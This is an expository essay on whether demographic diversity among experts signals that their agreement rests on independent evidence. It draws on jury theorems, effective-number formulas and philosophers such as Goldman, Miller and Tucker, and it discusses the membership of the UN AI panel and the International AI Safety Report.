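# Demographic diversity as a proxy for evidential independence among experts

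## What independent agreement means and why demographic diversity is taken as a sign of it

When many experts reach the same conclusion, outsiders usually count the agreement as a reason to believe it. That reason is stronger when the experts used separate data and methods, because each of them adds something to the case. If they all relied on one dataset or argument, most of them only repeat it. Outsiders can seldom tell which has happened, but they can much more easily see a mix of genders, ethnicities and nationalities, and many people take that mix as a sign that the experts reached their views separately.

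Suppose ten doctors look at the same scan of a patient's lungs and all report a tumour. In another hospital, ten doctors each run a different test on a similar patient (a scan, a biopsy, a blood test and so on), and all ten also report a tumour. The doctors who shared a scan can all go wrong together, because if the patient moved and left a shadow on the image, every competent reader will see it. If this happens with one healthy patient in twenty, ten readers will agree on a false alarm about that often. A hundred readers would do no better, because extra readers can catch slips of attention but not a fault in the image. If the ten different tests each gave a false alarm for one healthy patient in twenty, for unrelated reasons, they would almost never all do so for the same patient.

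The doctors with different tests have evidential independence, which the doctors with the shared scan lack. Experts' judgements are independent in this sense to the extent that, given the truth of the matter, one expert's error does not make another's more likely. The definition holds the truth fixed because experts who are all correct will also agree, and that agreement does not count against their independence. For example, one can consider only healthy patients and ask whether a false alarm from one doctor makes a false alarm from the next more likely.

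A common cause is anything that pushes several experts' judgements in the same direction, such as a shared dataset, teacher, funder, tool or argument. Error correlation measures how much two experts tend to be wrong in the same direction, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Most pairs of experts fall somewhere in between, and statisticians have formulas that use the correlation to calculate how many independent experts a group is equivalent to.

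### Varied people and varied thinking

If ten doctors from ten countries, half of them women, read the scan instead, the shadow would still be on the image. The change could help if medical schools in different countries teach different methods of telling shadows from tumours, because the new readers would then make their mistakes on different images. When nationality makes a difference, it does so through what the doctors learned or looked at.

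Rolin (2019), in *The Epistemic Significance of Diversity*, counts a group as cognitively diverse if its members differ in, for example, their styles of work, skills, perspectives or the evidence they can draw on. A group is socially diverse if its members differ in their moral and political values or in social location, which covers gender, ethnic identity, nationality and race. Demographic diversity, meaning variety in gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and similar categories, is the part of social diversity that a membership list can show.

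Cognitive diversity can arise without demographic variety. Rolin's survey of the field describes the philosopher Philip Kitcher's 1990 argument that the desire for credit can divide scientists between rival theories. A scientist who backs an unpopular theory that turns out to be true will share the credit with few others, so some will work on it even when everyone agrees that its rival looks better. Miriam Solomon, another philosopher, argues that different mental shortcuts can divide scientists in a similar way. The philosophers Helen Longino and Alison Wylie think that social diversity is valuable to science, but Rolin reports that even they accept that it does not automatically produce cognitive diversity, and that cognitive diversity does not automatically produce better results. The current dispute is about the conditions under which social diversity leads to cognitive diversity and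 cognitive diversity leads to better results.

Cognitive diversity is not quite the same as evidential independence either. A radiologist, a physicist and a statistician have different skills and will catch different mistakes in the reading of a scan, but all three still depend on the same image.

*Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three concepts of diversity that people use without noticing the difference. A group is diverse in the egalitarian sense when its members are spread evenly over the categories, and in the representative sense when its make-up matches that of some wider population. It is diverse in the normic sense when few of its members belong to the category that society treats as the norm. The paper's example is a Sikh festival in Vancouver. The crowd had low egalitarian diversity because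 most of it belonged to one religion, but high normic diversity because Canada's majority is Christian. It was also representative of North American Sikhs if the main sects attended in proportion to their numbers.

The choice between these concepts of diversity matters for independence. A panel whose members all come from one under-represented group is as diverse as possible in the normic sense, but they may all have trained in the same laboratory. If most people in a field use one dataset, a panel that faithfully represents the field will mostly use it too. Independence requires something closer to an egalitarian spread of datasets and methods, which is not what people usually mean when they call a panel diverse.

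### Why outsiders want a proxy

A proxy is an easily observed feature that people use to estimate one they cannot easily observe. Demographic variety is very easy to observe. Take the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a body of 40 experts that the United Nations created in 2025 to assess research on artificial intelligence (AI). The most common measure of egalitarian diversity, according to Steel and colleagues, is Blau's index:

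Blau's index = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of members in category i. The index gives the chance that two random draws from the group land in different categories. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, which works out at 0.499; two categories allow at most 0.5. The names and countries in the United Nations' *Panel Members* come to 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States and one from everywhere else. That gives 0.971, against a ceiling of 0.973 for 37 categories. Anyone with the list can do this in a few minutes.

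Nobody can do the same calculation for the panel's evidence, because it would require a record of which studies and arguments each member relied on and where they came across them. The public list gives only each member's nationality and a sentence or two about their posts and research interests. An outsider could in principle judge the evidence directly, but most people who consult experts do so because they cannot judge it themselves.

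A rough proxy may still be better than nothing. Demographic diversity works as one only if more diverse groups of the relevant experts tend to make less correlated errors on the kind of question they are answering. Whether they do is an empirical matter, and the answer could differ between fields.

### Justice, better inquiry and independence

People who want expert bodies to be diverse may be making any of three claims. The justice claim is that diverse membership is fair, because no group should be shut out of science or decisions that affect it. The inquiry claim is that diverse groups do better research or reach better conclusions. The independence claim is that when diverse experts agree, their agreement comes from separate judgements and so deserves extra weight.

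Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024), in *Virtual diversity*, complain that calls for diversity in science often merge the justice claim with the inquiry claim. They regard the justice claim as beyond argument. They think the inquiry claim is true only some of the time, because a wider mix of people does not always bring in the missing knowledge, and a debate that excludes nobody may never be settled, which can harm citizens who would otherwise have acted on the result. Other scholars of science would rate the benefits higher. Separating the two claims is useful whichever estimate is right, because people can easily offer evidence for one claim in support of another.

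Demographic diversity can improve a committee's inquiry without making its members' judgements independent. According to Rolin, Longino wants mixed committees because people more readily notice the values that have shaped a piece of research when those values differ from their own. Suppose the members of such a committee find faults in one another's reasoning and reach a better conclusion as a result. By then they have all heard the same arguments, so their final votes are probably less independent than the votes they would have cast before the discussion. If a committee of forty reaches a consensus through discussion, the public gets one well-examined judgement, which should not be counted as forty.

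Ten laboratories in one country, with demographically similar staff, may still produce highly independent results if they use different instruments and never communicate with each other. Kevin Zollman, whose work Rolin also covers, argues that limiting the exchange of information can keep a scientific community from settling on one theory too soon.

The justice-based case for fair membership would be just as strong even if demographic diversity were no evidence of independence.

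### What two AI panels ask of their members

Two international bodies, the UN panel and the Expert Advisory Panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, now assess the evidence on AI for governments. Governments commissioned the Safety Report series after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) contains the UN panel's rules. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set general principles for the Safety Report series and detailed procedures for its first report.

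| | UN panel | Safety Report's advisory panel |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of members | Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call; General Assembly appoints them | Countries at the Bletchley summit nominate one person each, as does the UN |
| Region | Geographical balance, with candidates from developing countries; at most two members of one nationality | One seat per nominating country |
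| Gender | Gender balance | No rule |
| Discipline | Outstanding expertise in AI and related fields; an interdisciplinary perspective | No rule for the panel; the report's writers should have a range of backgrounds and expertise |
| Employer | At most two members from one affiliation; no UN employees | No rule |
| Conflicts of interest | Candidates disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members keep doing so | Reports should be open about contributors' interests |

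Neither set of rules gives evidential independence as a reason for demographic balance. The UN resolution lists independence and inclusive participation as separate guiding principles. The United Nations says the panel is independent because its members make disclosures and serve in a personal capacity. It presents inclusion as a way to reduce information gaps between countries and give neglected regions a voice.

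In the debate over the UN's AI panel, "independent" means free from outside pressure. Tony Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that states fought over how much to insulate the panel from governments but largely agreed that it needed protection from big technology companies. Freedom from pressure is valuable, but an expert whom nobody has paid or pressured may still be relying on the same evidence as everyone else.

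Two of the UN criteria do come closer to evidential independence. The requirement for an interdisciplinary perspective calls for cognitive diversity, and the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* listed fields from machine learning and robotics to ethics and international law. The cap on affiliations limits one possible common cause, a shared employer. This cap was added late, since a draft that the United Nations (2025) circulated in June 2025 capped only nationality.

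The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the artificial intelligence panel on 12 February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries had applied. In a United Nations statement, Secretary-General António Guterres called the group "geographically diverse and gender-balanced" and promised "independent and impartial" assessments in the same sentence. He did not say that the panel's diversity was grounds for expecting independence and impartiality, but a reader could easily take it that way.

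The membership shows that people of different nationalities can share a workplace. On the United Nations list, the members from Senegal and Latvia both teach at Princeton, and one of the two Germans is at ETH Zurich with the member from Egypt. Eight members have posts at universities in the United States, but only two of them are American. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology firm, and the list shows members from Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy working for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. A shared employer does not prove shared evidence. For example, one of the Princeton members applies AI to the natural sciences, while the other studies its effects on society. Affiliation is also a proxy, but it at least identifies a place where people might pick up the same data and arguments.

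The panel's first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), presents a "broad consensus" but does not require any member to endorse every point, so outsiders cannot tell how many members support a given finding. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the report's claims about AI capabilities rest heavily on evidence from AI developers or people close to them. They argue that independence also depends on whose evidence a panel admits. Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the coauthors say they have no evidence of capture. Their point about evidence is the closest the public debate over the panel has come to addressing evidential independence.

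The Safety Report's rules ask for experts "across a breadth of views" and for diverse backgrounds "where relevant". In the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, Michelle Donelan, then the responsible minister, said the advisory panel would ensure a diverse range of opinions, which is a version of the inquiry claim. In practice, the countries choose the panel's members, and about half of the 31 people on the July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* worked for a government department or agency.

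The latest edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists panel nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States was on the 2025 list but is not on this one. In this edition, "independence" means that the writers had full discretion over the text. The 32 nominees gave only technical feedback, so the text is not their joint verdict.

The two bodies also share people. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the report and members of the panel. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee on the 2025 list, is also a member of the panel. Both publications use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem policymakers face because AI changes faster than evidence about it arrives. The idea may well be right, but its appearance in both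 publications amounts to less than two separate confirmations. Readers can't tell this from the long list of nationalities behind each document.

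## How shared evidence limits what expert agreement can show

Experts who judge independently seldom make the same mistake, so when they agree they are probably right. In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier simulated groups whose members differed in skill but gave independent and unbiased answers. At every group size and mix of skill they tried, answers that were closer together tended to be closer to the truth. People seem to reason this way too. In six experiments with 1,197 participants in the UK, they trusted informants who agreed even when they knew nothing else about them, though less so when the informants were systematically biased. But the paper also cites evidence that people often fail to notice when informants depend on the same information.

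### Multiplying likelihood ratios

A report's likelihood ratio is the chance of receiving it if the claim is true, divided by the chance of receiving it if the claim is false. A report with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence about the claim, and larger ratios mean stronger support. Updating on a report means multiplying the odds of the claim by the ratio.

To put invented figures on the hospital example, suppose one patient in a hundred has a tumour, so the odds are 1 to 99. A scan detects 90 per cent of tumours and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy patients, so a positive scan has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18. After one positive scan the odds are 18 to 99, a probability of 15 per cent. If an equally accurate blood test is also positive, the odds rise to 324 to 99, or 77 per cent. A third positive test of the same quality raises the probability to 98 per cent.

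Multiplying by 18 each time is correct only if the tests are independent given the truth. In general, the ratio for the second report has to take account of the first:

P(second report | claim true, first report) / P(second report | claim false, first report)

With separate tests, the first result doesn't change either probability, and the ratio stays at 18. If the second doctor instead reads the same scan as the first, and both read it accurately, the second will report a tumour whenever the first does, whether the image shows a tumour or a shadow. Both probabilities are then 1, so the ratio is 1, and the patient's chance of having a tumour stays at 15 per cent however many doctors read the scan. Someone who mistook three readings of one scan for three separate tests would put that chance at 98 per cent.

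### The effective number of experts

Experts often have to estimate a quantity rather than answer yes or no. Suppose n experts do so, and an outsider takes the average of their estimates. The experts are equally reliable, in the sense that their errors all have the same variance σ², and the average correlation between two experts' errors is r. The error of the average then has the variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

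If r is 0, this is σ²/n, so a hundred experts cut the variance to a hundredth. If r is 1, it is σ², and the average is no better than one expert's guess. In between, one can ask how many fully independent experts would give an average with the same variance. That is the effective number of experts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.1, ten experts are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, a hundred to 9.2, and a million to slightly less than ten. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of experts is equivalent to more than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out bounds of this kind for dependent sources in general and described them as "remarkably low".

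The formula assumes that the experts are equally reliable and that their estimates are simply averaged. An outsider who knew which experts were better, or which ones had unusual sources, could do somewhat better by giving those experts more weight. Errors can also be negatively correlated, though this is rare. Two experts whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 tend to err in opposite directions, and their average is as accurate as that of four independent experts.

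The formula lets us compare the effects of varied evidence and varied people. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 100 experts. Sharing evidence adds 0.28 to the correlation between two experts' errors, and sharing a demographic group adds 0.02. If all the experts belong to one group and use the same body of evidence, the average correlation, r, is 0.30. If they come from two equal groups but still use the same evidence, each expert shares a group with only 49 of the other 99, so r is 0.28 + 0.02 × 49/99, or about 0.29.

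| The 100 experts | Average r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| One evidence base, one group | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| One evidence base, two equal groups | 0.29 | 3.4 |
| One evidence base, each expert from a different group | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| Two equal evidence bases, one group | 0.16 | 6.0 |
| Ten equal evidence bases, one group | 0.05 | 18.2 |

With these figures, even the greatest possible demographic variety adds almost nothing to the effective number of experts, while a second body of evidence nearly doubles it. But this result depends entirely on the two figures chosen at the start. Swapping them, so that sharing a group adds 0.28 and sharing evidence adds 0.02, gives an effective number of 6.0 for two demographic groups with the same evidence and 3.4 for two bodies of evidence within one group. People who disagree about whether demographic diversity indicates independence can accept all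 of this arithmetic, because their dispute is about the size of the group effect, an empirical question that researchers have tried to answer by comparing diverse groups with uniform ones.

A group can also matter by affecting which evidence its members see. With the original figures, if there are two groups and two bodies of evidence, and each group uses only one of them, the effective number is 6.4, and nearly all of the gain comes from the evidence. An outsider who could see only the demographic mix would still be right to take it as a good sign, because the two groups use different evidence. If half of each group used each body of evidence, the effective number would again be 6.4, but the outsider could learn almost nothing about why from the mix. A good proxy therefore doesn't need a large direct effect, as long as it is reliably correlated with something that has one.

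### Juries that share their evidence

The classic result for yes-or-no questions comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group that decides by majority vote. He assumed that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

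Few people believe that a large enough crowd is infallible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) suggests treating theorems that reach this conclusion as arguments against their own premises. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller wants a trustworthy consensus to include varied people as well as varied evidence, and adds that it is unclear which actual cases meet Condorcet's conditions, or how anyone could tell.

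Voters can be correlated even if they do not influence each other, because they have common causes. A secret ballot therefore does not guarantee independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give the example of a courtroom in which sunny weather makes jurors think better of the defendant. To an observer who already knows that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence of sunny weather, and so it raises the probability that the next juror will also acquit.

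The common cause that matters most for experts is evidence. In Condorcet's model, the truth influences each vote directly, as if each juror had viewed the crime from a different angle. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) instead have the truth influence the evidence, which then influences the votes. They argue that this describes all courtroom juries and many expert panels. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, every juror sees the same misleading evidence. Similarly, an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and hears that ten jurors have voted to acquit would naturally conclude that the evidence is misleading and that the eleventh juror will probably acquit too.

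In this model, a juror is competent if they are more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. The ideal observer makes the best possible use of the evidence but does not know the truth. As the jury grows, the majority becomes certain to agree with the ideal observer. But its chance of being right approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading, because extra jurors can correct only misreadings of the evidence.

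Suppose guilt and innocence are initially equally likely, each juror reads the evidence correctly 60 per cent of the time, and the evidence points the right way in nine cases out of ten. (These figures are invented, but the formulas are those of Dietrich and List.) If ten jurors all vote to convict, the probability of guilt is 98 per cent on Condorcet's assumptions, but 89 per cent if the jurors share their evidence. With shared evidence, further votes can never raise the probability above 90 per cent, so a court that requires 95 per cent could never convict, however many jurors agreed.

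A larger majority also need not be stronger evidence. In a very large jury of this kind, a 60 per cent vote for conviction supports guilt as strongly as a unanimous one, because 60 per cent is what one would expect if the evidence pointed to guilt. The size of the majority depends on how easy the evidence is to read. Misleading evidence can also be very easy to read, in which case nearly all the jurors reach the wrong verdict.

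Theorists had studied other kinds of dependence, such as some voters copying opinion leaders. In those models, the probability that the majority is correct still approaches 1 as the group grows, only more slowly, provided the votes are not too highly correlated. When voters share evidence, that probability approaches a lower limit.

Dietrich and Spiekermann extend the result to all common causes. They call a problem easy if the evidence and circumstances make each person more likely to be right than wrong, and hard if they make each person more likely to be wrong. A team of doctors who rely on a pregnancy test that has given a rare false negative face a hard problem. In the simplest version of the model, each person is right with probability p on easy problems and 1 − p on hard ones. As the group grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the share of problems that are easy.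 If 80 per cent are easy and p is 0.6, a single person is right 56 per cent of the time and a huge group 80 per cent. The group is well worth consulting, but the evidence and circumstances its members share limit its accuracy. If most problems were hard, larger groups would do worse than smaller ones.

Even the results of the ten doctors with ten different tests may have a common cause, since something unusual in the patient's body could throw off several tests at once. Complete independence is probably rare in practice, so it is more useful to ask how many common causes a group has and how strong they are. The encyclopedia includes shared language, concepts, methodology and hypotheses among its common causes. People from one country or social group might well have some of these in common. If so, mixing groups would weaken those causes but not the ones that all the groups share. The jury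 theorems are consistent with such an effect but don't specify its size.

### Followers and second opinions

Experts also rely on each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a novice should do when experts disagree and one side has more supporters. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower is as reliable as the guru, since they always hold the same opinion, but the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio for a second report is 1.

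Even a follower who agrees with the guru only 80 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent, adds no support if that rate is the same for true claims and false ones. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A second expert's agreement adds support only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

A second expert's agreement can be independent of the first's opinion in two ways. The second expert may bypass the first, for example by running a separate experiment. Or the second expert may listen to the first one's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and agree only after finding answers to them. Goldman thinks novices can often presume some independence of this kind among scientists, because scientists criticise each other. But when experts are divided, a smaller group that is more reliable and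 more independent can outweigh a larger one. Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists.

Goldman notes that a whole discipline can share a bias. He cites feminist philosophers' concern that a field which excludes or underrepresents some standpoints may fail to gather certain evidence or see its significance. Agreement within such a field would be weaker evidence than it seems, and a novice would have great trouble finding that out.

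Two philosophers have replied that Goldman gives too little weight to the agreement of people who follow others. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the guru example is unconvincing. He offers a qualified defence of relying on the number of experts who hold each view. He still accepts part of Goldman's principle, which he explains with what economists call an information cascade. For example, people may choose between two restaurants one after another, each with a private hint about which is better and knowledge of the earlier choices. If the first two pick the same place, the third may sensibly follow them even against their own hint, and so may everyone after that. A hundred diners may then have chosen sensibly while relying on little more than two hints between them.

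The other reply comes from Jennifer Lackey, whose 2013 argument Barnett presents in *Belief Dependence* through a story about an exam. Someone who wants to cheat sees that Anna has one answer and that Beth and Chad have another, but Chad copied from Beth. It seems obvious that Chad's answer should not count. Lackey points out that the story leaves out how Chad copied. His agreement adds some evidence if he checked Beth's working, or even if he only satisfied himself that she was good at logic, since the cheat then has another reason to think she is. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence. She agrees that Chad's answer adds nothing if he would have copied anyone, but she attributes this to his irrationality. On her view, the beliefs of equally rational people can depend on the same source and still count for more than a single belief.

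Her case is strongest when the dependence is partial. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe two experts who form the same opinion from the same newly published book. Both know the field, so each could have noticed if the book was wrong. A novice has more reason to accept the opinion after hearing both experts than after hearing one. This fits the jury model well. The second expert helps show that the first has understood the book, but a fault that no expert could detect from reading it would mislead both.

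Barnett answers Lackey with a case in which everyone is rational. Dawn can tell the sex of a chicken from the way it moves its head, and millions of other people can tell from the way it struts. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker who knows all this should think the two equally likely, because the disagreement is only between two equally reliable methods. According to Barnett, if one could have predicted with certainty that two people, or twenty, would agree, their shared belief counts only as much as one person's belief.

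It would make no difference if the millions came from every country in the world, as long as they all watched the strut. A version of Goldman's principle, with Lackey's qualification, seems to survive the exchange. Checking and choosing one's sources are forms of partial independence, and the credit a follower deserves depends on how much of either they have done.

### Diverse estimates and diverse methods

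Advocates of diversity often cite two results by the social scientist Scott Page. The diversity prediction theorem, which Page presented in *The Difference* (2007), concerns a group whose members each estimate a number. It holds for any set of estimates:

(error of the average)² = average of (individual error)² − average of (distance from the group's average)²

Page calls the last term diversity. Suppose the true value is 10 and three people estimate 6, 12 and 15. Their average is 11, so its squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 16, 4 and 25, which average 15. The squared distances from 11 are 25, 1 and 16, which average 14. Subtracting this diversity from the average individual squared error gives 15 − 14 = 1, the squared error of the average. If the three had estimated 14, 15 and 16, their average would have been 15 and its squared error 25, almost as large as the average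 individual squared error of 25.7.

Diversity in this theorem is the spread of the estimates, regardless of who made them. Three people with very different backgrounds who all say 15 have a diversity of zero. The theorem does not imply that more spread makes a group more accurate, because wild guesses increase both the spread and the individual errors. Nash (2014), in *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error*, notes that people often cite the theorem to promote social diversity. His own model predicts that groups with more widely spread judgements will make larger collective errors, and 3,053 surveys of economists' views on the US economy strongly supported this prediction. The finding is compatible with the theorem, which is true by algebra, because the economists' individual errors grew by more than the spread of their estimates did.

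The theorem is hard to use in defence of a consensus, because the benefit of diversity in its formula comes from averaging out disagreement. When experts all give the same estimate, the diversity term is zero and the group is exactly as accurate as its members.

The other result comes from a 2004 simulation of problem-solving by Lu Hong and Page. Agents searched for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each agent had a short list of step lengths, such as 3, 7 and 11. It tried them in order, moved whenever a step led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. The next agent then started from that point. A team picked at random usually reached a higher value than a team of the agents that did best alone. The best agents tended to have similar lists and to get stuck in the same places, while a member of the random team could often move on from where another had stopped.

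Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a random team will beat a team of the best agents. The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem in 2014. One of its conditions is that some agent in the population can improve on any solution short of the best. A large enough random team will contain every type of agent, so it cannot get stuck. The team of the best, drawn from a huge population, consists of copies of the single best agent, and another condition ensures that this agent sometimes fails. Thompson argued that these assumptions leave hardly anything to prove. She also thought that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness in a search, which computer scientists already knew about, rather than those of diversity.

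Thompson's criticism of the theorem seems right, although the simulation still fairly illustrates how similar experts can get stuck at the same point. But the simulated agents differ only in their lists of steps. This is a narrow form of cognitive diversity, which Page distinguishes from identity diversity. He expects identity diversity to help only where it brings different ways of thinking that suit the task. The agents also work as a team and give a single answer. If the result carries over to human groups, it supports the inquiry claim but not the independence claim.

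### When more varied evidence confirms less

The variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy is the claim that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that the thesis has exceptions.

In their model an instrument either works, in which case its reports are always true, or is a dud that gives reports at random. Suppose, with invented figures, that one instrument in five works and that a dud gives a positive report one time in ten. A scientist can take two readings from one instrument or one reading from each of two, and in either case both readings come out positive. The likelihood ratios are as follows:

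One instrument: (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1²) / (0.8 × 0.1²) = 26

Two instruments: ((0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1))² = 12.25

Two positive readings from one instrument give more than twice as much support as one positive reading from each of two instruments. A faulty instrument would give two positive readings in a row only one time in a hundred, so the second reading is good evidence that the instrument works. With two instruments, each reading is weaker evidence that the other instrument works. The advantage of using one instrument disappears when instruments are more reliable. If three in five worked, the likelihood ratios would be 151 for one instrument and 256 for two.

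The result depends on how a dud behaves. The duds in the example make a fresh random error each time, whereas a blurred scan misleads every reader in the same way. If instead one dud in ten always reports positive and the rest always report negative, a second reading from the same instrument adds nothing and the ratio stays at 3.5, while two instruments still give 12.25. François Claveau found in 2013 that the thesis holds again if unreliable sources are treated as consistently biased, at least when the choice is between full dependence and full independence. Experts who share a flawed dataset are more like the instrument that always gives the same reading, so the exception that Bovens and Hartmann discovered gives little reason to trust their agreement.

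However, Claveau found exceptions even with biased sources once he allowed for degrees of independence. Two partly linked sources can sometimes support a hypothesis more than two wholly separate ones. He and Olivier Grenier later showed that the thesis can fail whatever the probability that the sources are unreliable, and concluded that it is at best a rule of thumb. An outsider who learns that a panel has drawn on several kinds of evidence will usually be right to trust its agreement more, but still needs some idea of how reliable each kind is.

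## Miller's case for requiring both varied evidence and varied people

Varied evidence usually makes agreement more convincing, but people decide which evidence to gather, pay for it and judge what it shows. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that an outsider should therefore examine the people who agree as well as their evidence. He makes social diversity a separate requirement, even though he thinks it is a poor guide to whether the evidence is varied.

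### Agreement as a fact to explain

Miller considers an outsider who cannot check a claim and knows only that the experts agree on it. He says the outsider may infer that the claim is true if the experts' knowledge is the best explanation of their agreement. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. For example, someone who hears squeaking in the kitchen, then finds gnawed cheese and a hole under the cupboard, infers that there is a mouse because a mouse best explains all three. The inference can fail, so Miller says only that such a consensus is likely to rest on knowledge.

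For Miller, a consensus is a claim that a community has jointly accepted as its position, though some members may privately doubt it and a few may openly reject it. For example, there is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS because researchers and doctors rely on this claim in their work and hardly anyone takes the few dissenting scientists seriously.

The outsider has to rule out three other explanations for the experts' agreement. The first is luck, as when someone reads the right time from a stopped watch. The second is what Miller calls epistemic misfortune, in which misleading evidence or a common bias keeps the experts in error and they have little chance of finding out. The jurors who all see the same misleading hair at a crime scene are in this position. The third is that the experts agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth. In 1956, for example, leading geneticists wrote a report on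 radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when the consensus meets three conditions, each a matter of degree. The first, social calibration, is that the experts share standards of evidence, formal methods and a basic picture of what they are studying. The second, apparent consilience, is that varied lines of evidence all seem to support the claim. The third, social diversity, is that the people who agree are socially varied.

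Social calibration is meant to exclude agreement that is only verbal. At a United Nations population conference in Cairo in 1994, for example, countries approved a document that let each of them interpret key terms, such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights", in its own way. Socially calibrated experts can still disagree about a good deal. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they use the same mathematics, and Miller would limit their consensus to what that mathematics implies about observations.

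This condition limits evidential independence. Shared concepts and methods are among the common causes that limit a jury's accuracy, and if they are faulty, all the calibrated experts may err together. Miller needs them because without them the experts would have no single claim to agree on. Even when a consensus meets all his conditions, its members are therefore independent only within the framework they share.

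### Different biases that push the same way

Goldman, with his example of the guru, had asked whether individual experts reached their beliefs separately. Miller objects that experts who divide up the work and criticise each other often do better than isolated ones, although their beliefs then depend on each other. He prefers a 2003 proposal about groups of experts by Aviezer Tucker, a philosopher of history. According to Tucker, knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus that is uncoerced, large enough and "uniquely heterogeneous". The last condition means that the people who agree share no extraneous trait, such as an ideology or a financial interest, that could explain their agreement. Tucker compares this to a controlled experiment, in which the treatment is the likely cause of any effect if it is the only thing the people in the test group have in common.

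In the blog post *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, Godfrey (2025) quotes two examples from Tucker's book *Our Knowledge of the Past*. Tucker describes the people who accept evolution as a mix of secular people and religious people of many faiths, and creationists as exclusively biblical fundamentalists, almost all of them American Protestants. He concludes that the best explanation for the creationists' agreement is how they read Genesis. In the other example, the four scientists who agree are a professor, her assistant, her former student and an untenured colleague who needs her vote. Tucker thinks a consensus is usually large enough when it includes hundreds of people who are "geographically, institutionally, and professionally dispersed".

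In both examples, the trait that matters is one that could have produced the belief. The professor would have the same influence over the four scientists even if they came from four continents. Tucker's condition therefore requires something more specific than demographic variety, and an outsider can apply it only with some idea of what might bias people on the question.

Miriam Solomon had already argued in 2001 that a mistaken consensus can form without any such shared trait. She uses the term "decision vector" for anything that inclines a scientist towards a theory, including data, pride, ideology and a taste for simplicity. Different vectors can happen to push different scientists towards the same theory. Tucker replied that this is too improbable to be a good explanation. If there are n groups with different biases, the chance that they all accept the claim is

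P(C | B₁) × P(C | B₂) × … × P(C | Bₙ)

where P(C | B₁) is the chance that the first group accepts it given its bias, and so on. The product shrinks as groups are added, and Tucker expects it to be far smaller than the chance that the groups would agree if they had knowledge.

Miller points out that multiplying the individual probabilities gives the chance of complete agreement, which a consensus does not need. If each of 100 people is 95 per cent likely to accept a claim, the chance that all of them do is 0.6 per cent, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99 per cent. Tucker later accepted that his own argument works only against complete agreement. Miller adds that people who know the truth may still fail to agree, because of rivalry or misunderstanding, so one cannot assume that knowledge makes consensus likely. He also thinks groups with opinions on many subjects are almost bound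 to agree on some of them by accident. In his survey of the debate, he gives the example of the leaders of the world's orthodox religions, who disagree about the most basic doctrines but all reject homosexuality.

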